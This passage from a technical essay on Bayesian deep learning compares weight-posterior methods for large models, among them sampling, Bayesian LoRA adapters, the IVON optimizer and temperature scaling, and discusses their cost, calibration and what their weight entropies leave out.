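| | Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, 73 million | Log probability of the correct class | −0.56 | −0.31 |
| | Calibration error | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3, 218 million of 8 billion | Detection of unfamiliar text | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| | Loss on English text | 4.20 | 4.40 |

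The table compares the first two networks with ensembles, the third with a network whose weights are averaged over the end of training, and Llama 3 with ordinary fine-tuning. Sampling equals or beats these baselines in every row except the last, although Sommer and Rügamer say the table shows it doing so consistently. If the loss in that row is in nats per token, the increase of 0.20 raises the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 22 percent. Whether better detection is worth the higher perplexity depends on what the model is for. The four examples are also a selection, and two come from a paper that Sommer and Rügamer both co-wrote.

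*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) presents a sampler that moves through weight space at constant speed and changes direction according to the slope of the log posterior. It relies on the noise from estimating that slope on a random batch, whereas other samplers add random noise at each step. Batch noise is stronger for some weights than for others, which distorts the sampled distribution. The sampler reduces this distortion by rescaling each weight according to how noisy its gradient has been.

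Sommer and colleagues tested the correction on a ten-dimensional Gaussian with a known answer. Rescaling lowered their measure of squared bias from 0.245 to 0.038, compared with 0.0001 for the same kind of sampler with exact slopes. For a weight with mean zero, a squared bias of 0.038 means the variance is wrong by about 28 percent and the entropy by 0.12 to 0.16 nats. This error may hardly change averaged predictions, but if it occurred in every weight of ResNet-18, the total entropy error would be more than a million nats.

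### A thousand runs per prediction

The larger computational burden comes after training, when the network makes predictions. Averaging a prediction over 1,000 samples requires 1,000 runs of the network. Sommer and Rügamer put the prediction time for recent sampled networks at up to 1,000 times that of an ordinary network, even with the work divided among ten cores, and call this the key practical bottleneck. Their figure excludes the time to load the samples. For the 8-billion-weight model, reading all 16 terabytes from disk at 10 gigabytes per second would take 27 minutes.

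They recommend saving all the samples, since disk space is cheap, and later distilling them into a smaller set that predicts as well. This makes sense for prediction, but a set chosen for its predictions no longer represents the posterior. We can't use it to estimate the averages needed to compute the entropy unless each member has the correct statistical weight.

A network can also pass a mean and a variance through each layer instead of sampling weights. In *Flowing with Confidence*, De Kruiff, Coscia and colleagues (2026) do this for models that generate images and crystal structures, and get a confidence score with about as much computation as one ordinary run. A small additional network sets the amount of noise in the weights separately for each input. This helps spot bad outputs, but it means the weights have no single distribution, and so no single entropy.

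Sommer and Rügamer answer the objection that simpler approximations will always scale at least as well as sampling. They accept that this may be so, but argue that better predictions justify sampling when both need similar amounts of computation. Another objection is that some approximations provably recover certain features of the posterior. They reply that the proofs need assumptions that often fail for neural networks, whose posteriors have many peaks. This reply is good if the aim is prediction, but less convincing for entropy, because samples alone don't give a value for it.

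Critics also say that nobody could store many copies of a model like GPT-5. Sommer and Rügamer respond that any organization able to train such a model can afford the storage, and that everyone else can't train it even once. Their response doesn't address the computation needed to run all the copies for every user. Sommer and Rügamer are less sure that language models need a weight posterior. In open-ended writing, many continuations are reasonable even if the weights are known exactly, and they say the benefit of measuring uncertainty about the weights is still unclear. They see a stronger case when the model chooses from fixed options, as in medical triage, and suggest sampling only a small part of the network.

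### Posteriors over adapters

Most Bayesian work on large language models already does this, using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA freezes a trained weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns. The posterior covers only the entries of A and B, which total 65,536, compared with 16.8 million in W₀.

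Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, introduced the first such method, Laplace-LoRA. It fine-tunes the adapter in the usual way and then fits a Laplace approximation around it. In the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, the adapters had about 6 million weights. A full covariance matrix for these would still take 144 terabytes, so Yang and colleagues used the Kronecker-factored version. Even then, one of the two matrices for each thin layer was as large as the frozen weight matrix and had to be compressed.

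One test of Laplace-LoRA used Winogrande, a set of commonsense questions with two possible answers. With the smallest training set, ordinary fine-tuning had an average loss of 3.15 nats, far worse than the 0.69 nats from giving each answer a probability of one half. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 31.2 percentage points. Laplace-LoRA reduced the loss to 0.60 nats and the calibration error to 2.1 points, with almost the same accuracy. A posterior over only the last layer's adapter had a loss of 0.98 nats and a calibration error of 22.8 points, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the other layers.

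Weight entropy plays a direct part in this method. Yang and colleagues set the width of the prior by maximizing an approximation to the evidence. In terms of the entropy h of the Gaussian, it is

ln p(D) ≈ ln p(D | ŵ) + ln p(ŵ) + h − P/2

where ŵ is the trained adapter and P is the number of weights in it. They could therefore use all the labeled data for training instead of holding some back to choose the prior.

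Laplace-LoRA added only 1 to 5 percent to the memory needed for fine-tuning and at most 14 percent to the time, even though the curvature was calculated ten times when once would have been enough. It adds more computation to prediction. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the method has to calculate derivatives through the whole model for every new input.

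Later methods make the posterior simpler:

- BLoB applies Bayes by Backprop to the matrix A and learns a single value for each entry of B.
- Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) adds noise to an adapter that someone has already trained. It searches for the largest noise level that keeps performance on a chosen data set within a tolerance.
- ScalaBL, the method in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, places a short list of random numbers between B and A, one for each rank. In a 32-layer model with two adapters per layer and one at the output, a rank of 8 gives only 520 uncertain values.

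With BLoB, doubling A and halving B leaves the model unchanged but raises the entropy of A by ln 2 per entry. For the adapter on one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that adds 22,713 nats. The relative entropy changes too, because the prior on A stays the same and B has no prior. With TFB, the entropy depends on the tolerance, a difficulty shared by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's flat boxes. ScalaBL's entropy covers only 520 numbers, because the method treats the rest of the adapter as known.

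The method that Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) present in *Bayesian-LoRA* adds about 420,000 parameters and a 20 percent training overhead. They report reductions of up to 84 percent in calibration error and 76 percent in loss for models with 7 to 30 billion weights. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, randomly mask whole ranks of the adapter instead of putting a distribution on each weight. If a mask switches each rank on or off, its entropy is at most about 5.5 nats for a rank-8 adapter.

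Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026), in *BaLoRA*, let the noise in the adapter depend on the input, which improved both accuracy and calibration. When they used it to predict an electronic property of porous crystals, its uncertainty matched the actual errors better than that of an ensemble of adapters. But the distribution over weights is different for every input, as in de Kruiff and colleagues' method. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) estimates the curvature at an already trained model without fine-tuning it.

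### What the frozen weights hide

The entropy of an adapter is conditional on the frozen weights. If Δ stands for the adapter, the entropy of the whole model would be

h(W₀, Δ | D) = h(W₀ | D) + average of h(Δ | W₀, D)

where D includes all the data from both stages of training and the average runs over the plausible values of W₀. Adapter methods calculate the entropy of Δ for a single value of W₀. They leave out the first term, which covers billions of weights, and they don't average the second.

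Keeping a posterior for only some of the weights can make the predicted variance too small. In the earlier model with a sensor that never goes off, suppose we freeze the sensor's weight, w₂, at zero and keep a posterior only for the other weight, w₁. The entropy of that posterior is −0.884 nats, which is correct for w₁. But if the sensor goes off and the input is (1, 1), the predicted variance is 1.01 when it should be 2.01. We could not detect this error from the posterior for w₁, however accurately we calculated it.

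A language model's frozen weights may be wrong about a subject absent from the fine-tuning data. An adapter posterior can still make the model less confident about that subject, because noise in the adapter affects its outputs on other subjects too. But the size of that effect reflects how precisely the fine-tuning data determine the adapter, not how well the original training data covered the subject. The adapter's relative entropy is easier to interpret because it measures what the fine-tuning data added to one particular model. The same quantity matters for guarantees like Lamb and colleagues', which include the original model in the prior.

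Yang and colleagues defend the choice to put no posterior on the original weights. They argue that large models are fairly well calibrated before fine-tuning, and that pretraining uses so much data that a posterior is less useful there. Fine-tuning, by contrast, often uses little data and makes models overconfident. This is a good argument about calibration, but a well-calibrated model can still have many weights that its data left undetermined.

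### Training every weight with IVON

IVON, the optimizer that learns a variance for each weight as it trains, covers the whole network. Shen and colleagues used it to train three versions of the language model GPT-2 from scratch on about 50 billion tokens, and compared them to versions trained with AdamW, the standard optimizer.

| Weights | AdamW perplexity | IVON perplexity | AdamW training time | IVON training time |
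|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 | 15.0 hours | 18.5 hours |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 | 37.5 hours | 44.7 hours |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 | – | – |

In the largest model, the improvement is about 0.03 nats per token. Shen and colleagues describe IVON's computational requirements as nearly identical to Adam's, but IVON took 23 percent longer for the smallest model and 19 percent longer for the next. They suggest that the extra time may come from drawing the weights and from an unoptimized implementation. IVON also used 6 percent more memory for the smallest model and 17 percent more for the next. It may have had a small advantage, because they searched for its settings on a smaller model but took AdamW's from earlier work.

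A user can run the IVON model once per prediction, using the average weights. Averaging over several draws from the posterior lowered the perplexity further, but only with more than eight draws, so this improvement multiplies the compute needed for every prediction. Calculating the entropy takes almost no compute, since it is a sum over the variances that IVON already stores, but it is still a mean-field entropy.

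The entropy also depends on a setting that stands for the number of training examples. Multiplying this number by ten, with the curvature unchanged, is equivalent to dividing the posterior's temperature by ten, and lowers the entropy of the largest model by 890 million nats. Shen and colleagues usually kept the setting close to the real number, but they raised it when fine-tuning on very small data sets. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025), which uses IVON to train adapters for a 3-billion-weight Llama model, also treats it as adjustable. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) uses the setting to control exploration in a language model that learns by trial and error. A lower setting adds more noise to the weights, so the model tries a wider range of answers. The width of the distribution then depends on how much exploration is wanted as well as on the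 data.

Other recent results are less favorable to IVON. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) adds a correction that lowered the perplexity of the 125-million-weight model, but tripling the batch size gave similar results for the same computation. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) tested IVON on a network with 83 weights, trained on 200 examples. Even with the best settings from an exhaustive search, IVON broke down in 14 of 20 runs, while the paper's own method gave a usable posterior every time. In one successful run, IVON made better predictions outside the range of the data. IVON can be stable at scale, as the GPT-2 results show, so the failures may be specific to tiny networks, but they are a reason to check more than one run.

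### Cheaper baselines

Temperature scaling is the simplest alternative to a posterior for calibration. It divides a trained network's raw outputs by a single number, chosen on held-out data, and doesn't change the weights. It needs only one run of the network per prediction, but it doesn't estimate weight entropy.

Yang and colleagues compared temperature scaling with Laplace-LoRA after setting aside a fifth of the training data to tune both. Laplace-LoRA had the lower loss on all six data sets, but by only 0.01 to 0.05 nats, and its calibration error was lower on five of the six. They called temperature scaling "very competitive". Tuning a single temperature could therefore have provided most of the large improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, if there were enough data to set some aside for tuning.

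Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, made a broader comparison, using models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and TFB at every size on the kind of test that earlier papers had used. They think this is partly because fine-tuning hardly matters on many of these tests. On one set of science questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2 to 91.8 percent, which left little uncertainty for an adapter posterior to capture.

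They then trained adapters for an 8-billion-weight model on Winogrande training sets of increasing size. The Bayesian methods estimated uncertainty better than ordinary fine-tuning when data were scarce, but the difference disappeared as the training set grew. The methods that averaged over ten draws were all much slower than a single run, and none was clearly faster than the others. Laplace-LoRA did not need repeated runs but was still slower than ordinary fine-tuning, and its memory use during prediction grew so quickly with model size that they consider it hard to scale.

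Unfamiliar inputs are a better test of what a posterior adds. When Samplawski and colleagues added heavy noise to medical images, ordinary fine-tuned models stayed confident in their wrong answers, while most of the Bayesian ones became much less certain. Temperature scaling again did about as well. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using a standard classifier. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at deciding which images to leave unclassified, but deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at recognizing images very different from the training data.

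Ensembles are a strong baseline in smaller networks too. On CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues averaged the predictions of 64 draws from one IVON posterior and reached 92.7 percent accuracy. An ensemble of five ordinary networks reached 93.6 percent with five runs per prediction, although it took five times as much training. An ensemble of five IVON networks did best, with 94.4 percent.

Bayesian adapters had their clearest advantage in choosing which data to label. Samplawski and colleagues started with ten labeled examples of a task that involves matching equations to graphs, then repeatedly chose ten more and retrained. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA gave the correct answers higher probabilities than ordinary fine-tuning did. ScalaBL did especially well, though four of the benchmark's five authors had also developed it. Some of the gain may come from the selection rule rather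 than the posterior, because the Bayesian methods chose examples by BALD and the others by the entropy of a single prediction. However, a single set of weights can't use BALD, which measures disagreement between the predictions of different sets of weights.
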